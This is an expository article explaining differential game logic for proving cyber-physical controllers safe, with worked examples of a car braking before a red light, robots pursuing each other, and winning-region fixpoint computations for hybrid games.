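# Proving controllers safe with differential game logic

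## Cyber-physical systems and the idea of a safety proof

Differential game logic (dGL) is a formal logic for proving that a computer can keep a physical system safe whatever its surroundings do. André Platzer, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced it in 2012. An engineer describes the physical system and its controller as a game between two players, traditionally called Angel and Demon. Here Angel is always the controller and Demon the environment, so "this car can avoid a collision" becomes "Angel can win whatever Demon does". The logic gives such claims an exact meaning and supplies rules for proving them.

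dGL extends an older logic of Platzer's, differential dynamic logic (dL), which has no opponent in it. Engineers have used dL and its proof software, KeYmaera X, on obstacle avoidance for ground robots, on railway systems and on the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, as Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports. Most of what goes into a safety proof is already there in dL, and a single car in front of a red light is enough to show it.

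### A car and a red light

A *cyber-physical system* is a physical process that a computer controls. In a car with automatic speed control, sensors measure position and speed, the computer picks an acceleration, and the engine or the brakes carry it out. The car then moves continuously according to the laws of mechanics, and the command stays in effect, even if it is wrong, until the computer picks the next one.

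Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so that it needs 40 metres to stop. At least once every half second, the computer chooses whether to brake or to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Fifty metres before the light, the car can still stop in time. But if the computer chooses to accelerate there and its next choice comes half a second later, the car is then moving at 21 metres per second and needs 44.1 metres to stop, with only 39.75 left, so no later command can stop it before the light. Whether a command is safe therefore depends on everything that could happen after it. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, describes the same problem with two cars, where the follower hits the leader some time after the mistake of continuing to accelerate when braking would still have worked.

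This makes testing a weak way to show safety. A failed test is good evidence that a controller is unsafe, and it helps locate the fault. But position and speed are real numbers, so the car can be in infinitely many situations, and as Platzer points out, no finite set of tests can cover them. In the example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can safely accelerate for half a second only if it is at least 54.35 metres from the light. A controller that wrongly permits acceleration at 54 metres or more at that speed would pass tests from 55 and 60 metres, but would run the light from 54.2. A tester could also try 54.2 metres, but would still have all the other speeds to check.

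A proof avoids this problem by treating position, speed and braking power as variables and deriving the conclusion for all their values at once. The proof first needs a mathematical model of the car.

### Writing the car down

A *state* of the model assigns a real number to each variable, such as the position x, the velocity v and the acceleration a. A *differential equation* specifies how fast a variable changes. The equation x′ = v means that the position changes at the rate v, and v′ = a means that the velocity changes at the rate a. The computer's commands, by contrast, change the acceleration instantly from one value to another. A *hybrid system* is a model with both kinds of change. A model that divides the motion into small time steps and treats everything as computation gives limited information about what happens between the steps, when a collision may well occur.

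Platzer writes hybrid systems as *hybrid programs*, in a small programming language that has differential equations among its instructions. The car looks like this:

`( ((?χ; a := A) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )*`

The instruction a := A sets the acceleration to its maximum A, and a := −b applies the brakes. Semicolons separate consecutive steps. The question mark denotes a test. If the condition χ fails, the run stops and no longer counts, so the car may accelerate only where χ holds, but it may always brake. The program then sets a clock t to zero, and the car moves along its differential equations for as long as the conditions after the & sign hold. Here they keep the car from rolling backwards and ensure that the computer runs again after at most ε seconds. The star repeats all these steps any number of times, including zero.

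The sign ∪ marks a *nondeterministic choice*, meaning that either side may run and the model has no rule for picking one. The model also leaves open the length of each stretch of motion (up to ε) and the number of repetitions. Modellers leave some choices open because they don't know what will happen, such as exactly when the driver in front will brake. They leave others open on purpose. A real speed controller takes account of gears, speed limits and passenger comfort, and a model that merely permits braking or acceleration covers all such controllers, as long as they respect χ.

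### What the claim means

Dynamic logic attaches a program to a *modal operator*, a symbol placed before a formula to turn a claim about the current state into a claim about other states. In dL, the formula [α]φ is true in a state if φ holds after every run of the program α from that state. Its counterpart ⟨α⟩φ is true if φ holds after at least one run. Since the motion may stop at any moment, "after every run" also includes the states the car passes through.

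Safety claims usually have the form P → [α]Q. P is the *precondition*, the assumption about the starting state, and Q is the *postcondition*, which has to hold afterwards. Such a formula is *valid* if it is true in every state, and validity is what a proof has to establish. With the light at position m and "car" as an abbreviation for the program above, Platzer's claim about the car is

`v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 → [car] x ≤ m`

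The braking distance is v²/2b, so the precondition assumes that the car could still stop in time if it braked immediately. The proof cannot cover a car already past that point, because no controller could stop it in time.

Whether the claim is valid depends on the test χ. A rule such as "accelerate only below 20 metres per second" would be no use, because it ignores the light. The right condition comes from following the worst case through. If the car accelerates for the full ε seconds, it covers vε + Aε²/2 and ends up with velocity v + Aε, from which it needs another (v + Aε)²/2b to stop. The two distances together must fit into m − x. Multiplying by 2b and collecting terms gives

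`2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)`

which, with the numbers used earlier, yields the 54.35 metres. (The survey prints x − m on the left, evidently a slip of sign.)

The claim is hard to prove because the star lets the car go through any number of rounds, and nobody can check them one by one. The standard remedy is an *invariant*, a condition that stays true through every round. Platzer's rule has three parts: the invariant holds at the start, one round of the loop preserves it, and it implies the postcondition. The postcondition x ≤ m is too weak to be the invariant, since a car one metre short of the light at full speed satisfies it but is about to violate it. The condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which means that the car can still stop in time, does work.

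The inequality v² ≤ 2b(m − x) holds at the start because the precondition includes it. It implies x ≤ m, because v² is never negative and b is positive. It remains to show that a single round preserves the inequality. While the car brakes, the difference 2b(m − x) − v² changes at the rate −2bv + 2bv, which is zero, so the inequality stays true. While the car accelerates, χ guarantees that the inequality still holds after ε seconds, and it also holds at any earlier moment because a shorter acceleration needs less room. These few lines of algebra prove the claim for every speed, every distance and every positive braking power.

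Reading [α]φ as "φ holds after every run of α" can mislead in two ways. First, a parked car also satisfies x ≤ m, so the safety formula alone does not ensure that the car is useful. Platzer therefore also states, with the ⟨α⟩ operator, that for every point on the road there is some position of the light that lets the car get there. Second, if a program has no complete runs from some state, [α]φ is true there for any φ, even a false one, so a modeller who writes tests that are too strict can prove something vacuous. The car model avoids this because the car can brake without first passing a test.

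A proof of this kind is also a proof about the model. Platzer illustrates this with the claim that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. The claim is false if someone throws the ball upwards, but it can be proved under the precondition that the ball starts at rest, gravity pulls downwards and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The last assumption keeps the algebra short, but no real ball satisfies it. Platzer remarks that renaming the ball's file to "car" and proving it again would not make any car safer, since the model would still describe a ball.

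### When some of the choices belong to somebody else

The two operators of dL no longer fit the question very well when the stationary red light is replaced by another driver. In [α]φ, every open choice counts against φ, including the controller's own. Everything the controller might do has to be safe, so the designer must already have found a test like χ that rules out the bad commands. In ⟨α⟩φ, every open choice counts in favour of φ, so the formula can be true just because the other driver gets out of the way. An engineer who wants to know whether the controller *can* keep clear of the other car needs the controller's choices to count for φ and the other driver's to count against it. Nesting the operators partly achieves this. The formula [β]⟨α⟩φ means that after every run of β, some run of α leads to φ. But that covers only one exchange of moves, and a drive through town has no fixed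 number of them.

Games have the right structure for a safety proof. Asarin, Maler and colleagues (1998), in *Controller Synthesis for Timed Automata*, define a *strategy* as a rule that determines which action the controller chooses in any position of the game. A strategy is *winning* if a controller that follows it wins whatever the environment does. In their first example, a one-round game, each side has two actions. With one set of winning positions, the environment can answer either action with a reply that makes the controller lose, so the controller has no winning strategy, though it would still win some plays if the environment chose badly. With another set, one of the controller's actions leads to a win whatever the reply. Platzer's claims about games all concern guaranteed wins, as in this second case.

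The games of dGL are *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player wins the other loses, and there are no draws. They also have *perfect information*, meaning that the players move one at a time and each knows the current state when choosing. Platzer (2014) notes in *Differential Game Logic* that games with simultaneous moves amount to games of imperfect information, and leaves them aside. Real sensors have measurement errors, so a model that lets the controller read the exact position gives the controller an unrealistic advantage. The modeller can avoid this by writing the error into the game.

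Platzer argues that a zero-sum game can model traffic, even though the other driver does not want a crash either, because the competition can be a device of the analysis. His example is the film robots WALL-E and EVE. WALL-E collects rubbish and wants to avoid bumping into EVE, but he does not know her program or her goal, so the only safe assumption is that she might do anything within her physical capabilities. If he has a winning strategy against an EVE who is trying to hit him, the same strategy works against one who has some other goal. This assumption is cautious, since a controller may have no winning strategy against the worst possible driver and still do fine among actual ones.

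### Where the logic came from

dGL has several ancestors, and its notation still shows them. The oldest is the dynamic logic of Pratt (1976), in *Semantical Considerations on Floyd-Hoare Logic*. Logicians of programs already had a way of writing "if P holds before the program runs, Q holds after it", which they owed to Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare. Pratt treated a program as a set of pairs, each with a starting state and a final state, and then observed that such a set is just what the logic of necessity and possibility needs to interpret its operators. That gave him [a]P for "after executing a, P holds" and ⟨a⟩P for the existence of a run that leads to P. His programs were ordinary computer programs, with no physics in them.

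Rohit Parikh introduced the second player in the 1980s. *The Logic of Games and its Applications* (Parikh 2003), a retyped version of a 1985 paper, starts from the observation that the connectives of programming languages also work for games. One can play one game after another, let a player choose between two games, or repeat a game until a player decides to stop. A program is the special case in which one player makes all the moves. Parikh added a *dual* operator, which makes the players change places, and the rule that a player who cannot move loses. He saw that two negations can often replace this operator outside loops but not inside them, where it appears to make the logic much stronger. This is the difficulty with the drive through town. However, his games were abstract and had no real numbers or differential equations.

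During the 1990s, control theorists and computer scientists looked for controllers that work despite disturbances, and treated the problem as a game on a hybrid system. *Hybrid System Games* (Nerode, Remmel and Yakhnis, 1996) is an early example. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000) considers cars on automated highways and aircraft that must stay out of each other's protected zones, which are cylinders with a radius of 2.5 nautical miles. Its method solves equations for the boundary of the set of states from which the controller can keep the system safe against every disturbance, then derives the control law from the solution. These equations often can't be solved exactly, so much of the work goes into approximating their solutions.

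Platzer's dL of 2008 extended Pratt's logic to hybrid systems by keeping its two operators and adding differential equations to the programs. dGL then added Parikh's dual operator to dL. Platzer's Symbolaris page, *Differential Game Logic for Hybrid Games*, dates the first technical report to March 2012 and the journal article to 2015. KeYmaera X implements the logic. This one extra symbol greatly changes what formulas mean, because a dL formula concerns a set of runs, while a dGL formula concerns the existence of a winning strategy. dGL took its problem from control theory but dropped the usual format of a single loop in which a controller plays against a physical plant. Its players can trade control at any point and at any depth of nesting. Platzer also proved that, from each state, exactly one player has a winning strategy, and that dGL can express things that dL cannot.

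## Writing the controller and the environment as players

A hybrid game looks almost exactly like a hybrid program. The grammar that Platzer gives for dGL contains the instructions of the car program, with the dual operator added at the end:

`α, β ::= x := θ | {x′ = θ & ψ} | ?ψ | α ∪ β | α; β | α* | αᵈ`

The bars separate the ways of building a game. Here α and β are smaller games, x is a variable, θ is a polynomial and ψ is a formula. In dGL, Angel, the controller, makes every choice unless a dual operator gives it to Demon, the environment, whereas dL does not assign the open choices in a program to any player.

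### Who moves and who loses

An assignment x := θ involves no decision. In a differential equation {x′ = θ & ψ}, Angel decides how long the motion lasts. She may choose zero, but ψ must stay true throughout the motion. If ψ is false from the start, she has no legal move and loses at once. She also loses at once at a test ?ψ if ψ is false; otherwise the test changes nothing.

In α ∪ β, Angel picks which of the two games to play, and she picks again each time play returns to this point. In α; β, the second game starts only if nobody has lost in the first. In α*, Angel decides before each round of α, including the first, whether to play it. She must eventually stop, because a play that never ended would have no winner.

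The dual αᵈ is the game α with the players' roles exchanged. In the lecture notes *Hybrid Systems & Games*, Platzer (2013) compares this to turning a chessboard around in the middle of a game, so that whoever was playing White now plays Black. The players exchange penalties as well as decisions, so (?ψ)ᵈ makes Demon lose if ψ is false.

The duality operator does not exchange the players' goals, because a game contains only rules and the formula around it states the goal. ⟨α⟩φ means that Angel has a strategy for reaching a state where φ holds, and [α]φ means that Demon has one. Both formulas are about the same game, with the same moves.

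Demon's choice, α ∩ β, abbreviates (αᵈ ∪ βᵈ)ᵈ. The outer dual lets Demon choose between the two games, but it also swaps the players inside α and β, so the inner duals swap them back. Demon's repetition, α×, similarly abbreviates ((αᵈ)*)ᵈ. In general, Angel makes a choice if it lies inside an even number of duals, and Demon makes it otherwise.

Platzer also defines a free assignment x := *, which sets x to any real number, as {x′ = 1}; {x′ = −1}. Angel chooses how long x rises and then how long it falls. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) uses x := ⊗ for Demon's version.

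| Angel's form | Demon's form | What the player decides | When that player loses at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{x′ = θ & ψ}` | `{x′ = θ & ψ}ᵈ` | how long the motion lasts | if ψ is false at the start |
| `?ψ` | `(?ψ)ᵈ` | nothing | if ψ is false |
| `α ∪ β` | `α ∩ β` | which game comes next | never |
| `α*` | `α×` | whether to play another round | never |
| `x := *` | `x := ⊗` | the new value of x | never |

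A small game from the same paper has loops of both kinds. Angel wants x > 0 at the end of

`( ((v := v + a)* ∪ (v := v − 1; a := *)); {x′ = v}ᵈ )×`

Suppose x is positive, v is −3 and a is 0.5. Angel takes the left branch and adds a to v six times, which brings v to zero. x then stays positive however long Demon lets time pass. If a is zero instead, the additions don't change v. The right branch lets Angel choose a better a for later, but it first lowers v to −4, and Demon can then wait until x is negative and end the game. Angel could avoid Demon's move by repeating her own loop forever, which is why endless repetition is banned. She wins exactly when x > 0 and either v ≥ 0 or a > 0.

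### The car as a game

The red-light example can now be written as a game. The car is at position x with speed v and must not pass the light at m. Its braking power is B, and the longest time between two of the computer's decisions is T. These were b and ε in the dL program.

`( (a := A ∪ a := −B); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}ᵈ )×`

In each round Angel chooses between accelerating and braking. Demon then decides how long the car moves, up to T, and whether there will be another round. Kabra and colleagues give the usual reading of these constructs. A duration that Demon chooses represents the delay before a controller next reads its sensors, and a loop that he controls represents a control loop that may run any number of times and has to stay safe throughout. The safety claim is

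`v² ≤ 2B(m − x) ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 → ⟨game⟩ x ≤ m`

Using the earlier numbers (20 metres per second, 50 metres to the light, A = 2, B = 5 and T = 0.5), suppose Angel accelerates in the first round and Demon lets the full half second pass. As before, the car can then no longer stop in time. Angel brakes in every later round, but Demon keeps asking for another full round, and in the sixth round of braking the car passes the light at about 6.6 metres per second. Demon stops the motion just afterwards and ends the game, so Angel loses.

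If Angel brakes from the start, the car stops ten metres short of the light. Demon cannot move it any further while she brakes, because any duration above zero would make v negative. He does not lose yet, since v ≥ 0 still holds and a duration of zero is legal. He can keep adding zero-duration rounds, but he has to stop eventually, and x ≤ m will be true when he does. A later section proves that always braking wins from every state that satisfies the precondition.

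### Why a check at the end is enough

The claim requires x ≤ m only in the final state, although safety means that the car is never past the light. The two conditions are equivalent in this game because Demon can make any moment the final one.

A strategy that wins for Angel against everything Demon can do must keep x ≤ m at every instant of every play, even in the middle of a round. Suppose the car were past the light at some instant. Demon could have played the same way up to that round, stopped the motion at that instant and declined another round. Angel would have made the same moves, because she chooses the acceleration before she knows how long the motion will last, and she would have lost. Nothing limits the number of rounds, so this holds however long the journey is.

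The argument holds only if Demon can stop the motion early. A modeller whose computer runs at exact intervals might add the test (?t = T)ᵈ after the motion. Demon would then lose whenever he stopped sooner, so the claim would cover only the instants at which the computer runs. This does no harm for a car that cannot reverse, since it stays past the light once it has passed it. But a drone that must stay above a minimum height could dip below it between two readings, and the claim would still hold. The argument also requires that x not change after the motion. If Angel could reset x after the motion, she could repair a violation before x was checked.

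### How this differs from a claim in dL

The dL claim had the form P → [car] x ≤ m, and the car program already contained the controller's rule, a test χ that restricts where the car may accelerate. dGL can express the same claim in terms of Angel, because ⟨αᵈ⟩φ is equivalent to [α]φ. The dual operator gives Demon control of the whole car program, including the choice to accelerate or brake. He loses if he accelerates where χ is false but can otherwise choose freely, and Angel has no moves. She therefore wins only if χ rules out every bad decision. To make the controller a player, the game instead lets Angel choose whether to accelerate or brake, and drops χ.

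Without χ, the dL claim would be false in every state with v ≥ 0, because some run of the program accelerates round after round until the car is through the light. The game claim would still hold, because Angel need not accelerate.

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, use both kinds of claim for a train that has to stop before a point e. Their dL model starts with blanks for the precondition and for a guard on each action, meaning a test that says when the action is permitted. Braking turns out to need no restriction, and the guard on acceleration is χ in other letters, apart from a strict sign. To find the precondition, they turn the model into a game and ask from which states the controller can win:

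`[((a := A ∩ a := −B); plant)*] safe`

where "plant" stands for the clock and the motion. The roles here are the reverse of the usual ones: Demon is the controller, and Angel decides about time and repetition. If the formula is true in some state, a real controller can copy Demon's strategy. If it is false, no controller can guarantee safety from there, so no guard, however clever, would help.

The dL claim therefore certifies one rule and every controller that obeys it, while the game claim establishes that some safe way of driving exists without specifying which accelerations are safe along the way.

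The dL and game formulations also differ when a controller gets stuck. Guards that are too strict can make a dL claim vacuously true, so Kabra and colleagues separately require that some guard always holds. In the game, a controller that fails its own test loses, so the same mistake makes the safety claim false. But Demon, the environment, also loses if it fails its test, so overly strict tests on Demon can still make the claim vacuously true.

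### WALL-E, EVE and the clock

Platzer's game for the two film robots casts them differently from the story about rubbish collecting. EVE plays Angel and wants to stay within distance 1 of WALL-E, who plays Demon. They move along a line. WALL-E has position w, velocity v and acceleration u, and EVE has e, f and g. With "near" for the condition (w − e)² ≤ 1 and "motion" for the differential equation `{e′ = f, f′ = g, w′ = v, v′ = u, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1}`, EVE's claim is

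`near ∧ v = f → ⟨( (u := 1 ∩ u := −1); (g := 1 ∪ g := −1); t := 0; motionᵈ )×⟩ near`

In each round, WALL-E picks his acceleration, EVE picks hers, and WALL-E decides how long they both move (at most one unit of time) and whether to play another round. EVE can win by copying his acceleration. The robots start with equal velocities, so the distance between them then never changes, however long WALL-E makes each round.

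If EVE has to choose first, the claim becomes false in every state that the precondition allows. In the first round, WALL-E answers with the opposite acceleration and lets one unit of time pass, after which the robots' velocities differ by 2. From then on he copies EVE, which keeps the difference at 2. By the end of the second round they are at least 2 apart, wherever they started. The robots' physics is the same as before, but EVE can no longer see WALL-E's acceleration before she picks her own. The order of moves in a game is therefore an assumption about what the controller can observe. If the real controller cannot observe the other side's current decision, it should move first in the game.

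Platzer's slides *Hybrid Systems & Games* give a simpler example, a cart that both players push. Each push changes the cart's acceleration by 2 in one direction or the other. Angel wants to move the cart at least 10 away from the origin, and she pushes after Demon. She copies his push in the first round and then always pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart never slows down. If she had to push first, Demon could cancel every push, and a cart at rest at the origin would stay there. Platzer notes that a hybrid system cannot express this difference, because its notation shows that there are choices but not who makes them.

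The robots' game also has a silent third party. Neither robot really decides how much time passes between two decisions. Platzer calls this third player the external environment, and deals with it by giving time to the opponent of whichever robot is under study. EVE has no reason to think that time will help her, so in her claim WALL-E controls the clock. This amounts to assuming that WALL-E and the environment work together. When WALL-E studies his own chances of getting away, he removes the dual from the differential equation and asks whether Demon can win:

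`near ∧ v = f → [( (u := 1 ∩ u := −1); (g := 1 ∪ g := −1); t := 0; motion )×] (w − e)² > 1`

There may be states from which neither robot can force a win in its own version of the game. Platzer counts these as draws, in which the environment decides the winner by helping one side. For example, suppose both robots are at the same place but WALL-E is moving away at a relative speed of 1. If he chooses how long each round lasts, he accelerates in every round, EVE can never reduce the relative speed, and he escapes. If EVE chooses, she sets the duration to zero every time, so he never moves.

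EVE can do this from any state within distance 1, so WALL-E's formula as written is false wherever its precondition holds. Letting the opponent choose how long the motion lasts is cautious in a claim about staying safe, but in a claim about reaching a goal it lets the opponent prevent any motion at all. A modeller can fix this by requiring a minimum duration, for instance by placing the test ?(t ≥ 1/2) after the motion, so that EVE loses if she stops it any sooner.

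### Claims that Angel wins for nothing

The same trick can make a safety claim worthless. If the car game has * instead of ×, Angel controls the loop and can choose to play no rounds. The claim is then true wherever x ≤ m, even when the car is one metre before the light at full speed. Platzer's slides label a similar claim about the cart "boring by skip". Demon should control the loop in a safety claim, though in a claim about reaching a goal it may well belong to the controller, which has to recognise when it has arrived.

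Leaving out the dual after the differential equation has much the same effect. Angel then decides how long the equation runs and chooses zero in every round, so the car never moves. *CESAR* contains a one-line game in which Angel can also win by choosing zero. Demon sets v to 1 or −1 and needs x ≠ 0 at the end, while Angel decides how long x follows x′ = v. If x starts at zero, Angel chooses zero duration and wins. Demon is the controller in that game, so this choice defeats the controller, whereas in the car game it would let the controller win without controlling the car.

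A missing t := 0 is harder to spot. Without the reset, the clock carries over from round to round, and once it reaches T, Demon can only choose durations of zero. The claim then covers only the first half second of the journey. A car ten metres from the light and travelling at 20 metres per second would count as safe, because with its brakes on it covers only 9.4 metres before the clock reaches T.

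Tests on the environment can go wrong in similar ways. If a modeller writes (?x ≤ m)ᵈ after the motion to say that the car stays behind the light, Demon loses whenever the car passes the light. Putting x ≤ m next to v ≥ 0 in the domain of the differential equation is no better, since it forces Demon to stop the car at the light as if there were a wall. The condition v ≥ 0 is legitimate in the domain because brakes stop pushing once a car is at rest.

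A less obvious mistake is to make an assumption that the controller can violate. For example, when Angel controls a car following Demon's, a modeller might assume that Demon always leaves a gap of ten metres, and test for this after each motion. Angel can then win by tailgating dangerously, because Demon fails the test when she closes the gap. The assumption should restrict only what Demon decides, such as how hard he may brake, and the model should test it directly after his decision.

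Mistakes in Demon's favour tend to come to light, because the proof fails and the engineer looks for the reason. Mistakes in Angel's favour produce a proof. One safeguard is to check that Demon wins where he ought to. For the car, this means proving

`v² > 2B(m − x) ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 → [game] x > m`

which says that a car too close to stop will pass the light if Demon plays well. The correct game satisfies this formula, and none of the faulty versions of the car game above does. It is also worth checking that Demon always has a legal move. The formula [round] true says that he can get through a single round without breaking a rule, unless Angel breaks one first. In the car game this fails only when v is negative. Demon then loses as soon as he begins a round, and for this reason the precondition of the safety claim includes v ≥ 0, though the claim would be valid without it.

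### Is a hostile environment too pessimistic?

Hills have no intentions, and few drivers are trying to cause a crash, so a controller that prepares for the worst possible opponent may be needlessly slow. Sometimes it also has no winning strategy. For example, if Demon could set the speed of the car in front to any value, no follower would be safe at any distance.

In his lecture notes, Platzer defends worst-case analysis with an example from his course. Students program a robot that must not collide with a "roguebot" under somebody else's control. If a student's robot takes an action that leads to a collision, the robot is faulty, whatever the person controlling the roguebot intended. An instructor who looks for a situation where the robot fails is in effect playing Demon, and when the instructor wins, the student learns of a case that simulations with a less adversarial roguebot would have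 missed.

This justifies preparing for what the other side might do, but the rules of the game can still limit Demon. In the car game, the condition t ≤ T limits him. Without it, he could let an accelerating car run past the light, so Angel could never safely accelerate. For other limits, Kabra and colleagues (2025) use Demon's tests, which can represent the physical constraints on an environment.

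Suppose the road has slopes that change the car's acceleration by up to S in either direction. Demon picks the slope s after Angel has picked a:

`( (a := A ∪ a := −B); s := ⊗; (?−S ≤ s ≤ S)ᵈ; t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a + s, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}ᵈ )×`

He can always pass the test by choosing s = 0, so Angel gets no empty win from it. In the worst case the car brakes downhill all the way, and its effective braking power is B − S. The precondition becomes v² ≤ 2(B − S)(m − x). With B = 5 and S = 1, a car at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40. If S were 5 or more, the brakes could not slow the car on the steepest descent, and Angel would have no winning strategy from any state in which the car is moving. An engineer can thus see exactly what each degree of pessimism costs, and can set S from a survey of the road. In return, the guarantee lapses on any road with a steeper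 slope. (Demon fixes the slope for a whole round here. *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) allows the players to give input during the motion, as a later section explains.)

dGL has no probabilities, so a test can rule a move out but cannot make it unlikely. If the steepest slope occurs on one road in a thousand, the car has to keep the longer distance on every road, or the modeller has to exclude the steepest one and accept the risk. Platzer has a separate logic for random behaviour, called stochastic differential dynamic logic.

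A powerful Demon does not always make the controller's task hard, though. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes a forest department that must keep the prey population x and the predator population y above given minimums. The populations follow x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy, with positive constants a, b, d and g. Angel, the department, may add animals at the start of each round but cannot remove any. Because funding is unpredictable, Demon chooses how long each round lasts, with no upper limit, and how many rounds there are.

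This Demon is far stronger than the one in the car game, but Angel has a simple winning strategy. Both rates of change are zero at x = g/d and y = a/b. If these equilibrium values are at or above the minimums and neither population starts above its equilibrium value, Angel adds just enough animals to reach them. The populations then stay constant however long Demon waits.

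## Winning regions: what the safety claim means

Trying out plays is enough to see whether Angel, the controller, has a winning strategy in a simple game, but not in a game with several nested loops. Platzer therefore defines the *winning region* of a game α for a set X of goal states as the set of starting states from which Angel can force the game to end in X, unless Demon loses earlier by breaking a rule. The formula ⟨α⟩φ is true in exactly the states in the winning region for the goal "φ holds". The safety claim about the car thus means that every state satisfying the precondition lies in the winning region for x ≤ m.

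### One clause for each operator

We write win(α, X) for Angel's winning region, where Platzer uses the symbol ς_α. The definition builds the winning region of a large game from the winning regions of its parts.

| Game | win(game, X) | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| `x := θ` | the states that land in X once x has the value θ | nobody chooses, so the new state must be a goal state |
| `{x′ = θ & ψ}` | the states from which the motion is in X at some time, with ψ true up to then | Angel stops at the right moment |
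| `?ψ` | the states of X in which ψ is true | Angel must pass the test and already be at the goal |
| `α ∪ β` | win(α, X) ∪ win(β, X) | Angel needs only one of the games to be good for her |
| `α; β` | win(α, win(β, X)) | Angel uses α to reach a state from which she wins β |
| `αᵈ` | everything outside win(α, the states outside X) | Angel wins wherever her opponent cannot force a non-goal state |
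| `α*` | the smallest set Z that contains both X and win(α, Z) | Angel is at the goal, or one more round brings her nearer |

Demon's operators are abbreviations, so their clauses follow from the clauses above. In α ∩ β, Angel must be able to win both games, so her region is the intersection of their winning regions. When Demon controls a differential equation, the state must be in X at every moment when he may stop. At his test (?ψ)ᵈ, Angel wins if the state is in X or ψ is false. For his loop α×, the region is the largest set Z that lies inside both X and win(α, Z).

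The clause for the dual operator assumes that if one player cannot force a result, the other can prevent it; the next section proves this. Platzer also lists separate clauses for Demon's region, which gives the meaning of [α]φ.

None of the clauses mentions a strategy. To check that they still describe what players can do, Platzer gives a second definition that represents the game as a tree. Each branching point belongs to one player, and a strategy for Angel keeps every branch at Demon's points and exactly one at each of her own. He proves, operator by operator, that a state belongs to win(α, X) exactly when Angel has a winning strategy in the tree that starts there.

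### Why pairs of states no longer suffice

In dL, the meaning of a program is a set of pairs, each with a starting state and a final state, as it was for Pratt. This fails for dGL, as two short games show. In x := 0 ∪ x := 1 Angel picks the value of x, and in x := 0 ∩ x := 1 Demon does. Both games can end with x = 0 or x = 1, so they have the same pairs, but Angel can force x = 0 only in the first.

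In the second game she can still force the result "x is 0 or 1", although she has no strategy that forces x to be 0 and none that forces x to be 1. This cannot happen in a program with one player, because any run that ends in a state where φ or ψ holds reaches φ or reaches ψ.

We can fix the problem with a set of pairs by recording more information. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2025) describes a version that assigns to each starting state all the sets of states into which Angel can force the game. For the first game, these are the sets that contain a state with x = 0 or a state with x = 1, with the other variables unchanged. For the second, they are the sets that contain both. Winning regions contain the same information, but they start from the goal instead of the starting state.

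### Memory and larger goals

Two properties follow from the clauses. The first is that strategies need no memory. Whether Angel can still win depends only on the current state, the rest of the game and the goal, so she gains nothing by remembering how she got there. EVE reacts to an earlier move when she copies WALL-E's acceleration, but the variable u stores that move as part of the state. If a controller needs to know something about the past, such as how often a valve has opened, the modeller has to add a variable that records it.

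The second property is *monotonicity*: if X is contained in Y, then win(α, X) is contained in win(α, Y). This holds because any strategy of Angel's that always ends in X also always ends in Y. The clause for the dual preserves inclusion too, since each complement reverses the inclusion and the clause takes complements twice.

### What repetition means

The clause for α* looks circular because it defines the region by a condition on the region itself. The lecture notes *Winning & Proving Hybrid Games* (Platzer 2013) derive this condition from two observations. Every goal state belongs to the region, because Angel can decline to play. Any state from which Angel can reach the region by playing one more round also belongs to it. A candidate Z must therefore contain both X and win(α, Z).

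Many sets can pass this test. For example, the loop (x := x)* never changes x, so if the goal is x = 0, every set that contains 0 is a candidate, including the whole number line. But from x = 5 Angel can never reach the goal, and the rules don't let her repeat the loop forever. The winning region is {0}, the smallest candidate.

A smallest candidate always exists. If Y and Z are both candidates, so is their intersection. By monotonicity, if Angel can force the game into the intersection from some state, she can also force it into Y and into Z from that state, so the state already belongs to both. The same holds for any number of candidates, and intersecting all of them gives the smallest. Mathematicians call this set a *least fixpoint* because one more round adds nothing to it.

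The winning region for Demon's loop, the usual loop in a safety claim, is defined as a *greatest fixpoint*. A set Z of safe states must lie inside X, because Demon may stop at once. From each state in Z, Angel must also be able to play one round and end in Z. The empty set meets both conditions but is useless, so the definition takes the largest set that meets them. Angel only has to stay in the set, without making progress, until Demon stops, which he must eventually do.

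Each fixpoint suggests a way to compute the region. For Angel's loop, we start with X and keep adding the states from which one round leads into the current set. For Demon's loop, we start with X and keep removing the states from which Angel cannot stay in the current set for one more round.

### A tank that always overflows

Suppose a tank must hold between 0 and 10 litres, and its level is a whole number. In each round the controller drains 0 or 1 litre, and then the environment adds 0 or 2. As a safety claim, with x as the level, this is

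`⟨( (x := x ∪ x := x − 1); (x := x ∩ x := x + 2) )×⟩ 0 ≤ x ≤ 10`

The computation starts with the levels {0, …, 10} and works backwards through a round. Before Demon's move, the level must be in {0, …, 8}, since he may add 2 litres. Before Angel's move, it may be as high as 9, because she can drain a litre, so one step shrinks the set to {0, …, 9}. Level 10 is removed because even if Angel drains a litre, Demon can bring the tank to 11.

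The next step applies the same reasoning to {0, …, 9} and leaves {0, …, 8}. After k steps the set is {0, …, 10 − k}, for every k up to 9, so the ninth step leaves {0, 1}. For a further round, Angel would have to leave a level that is still 0 or 1 after Demon adds 2 litres, and no such level exists. The tenth step therefore empties the set, and the controller has no winning strategy from any level.

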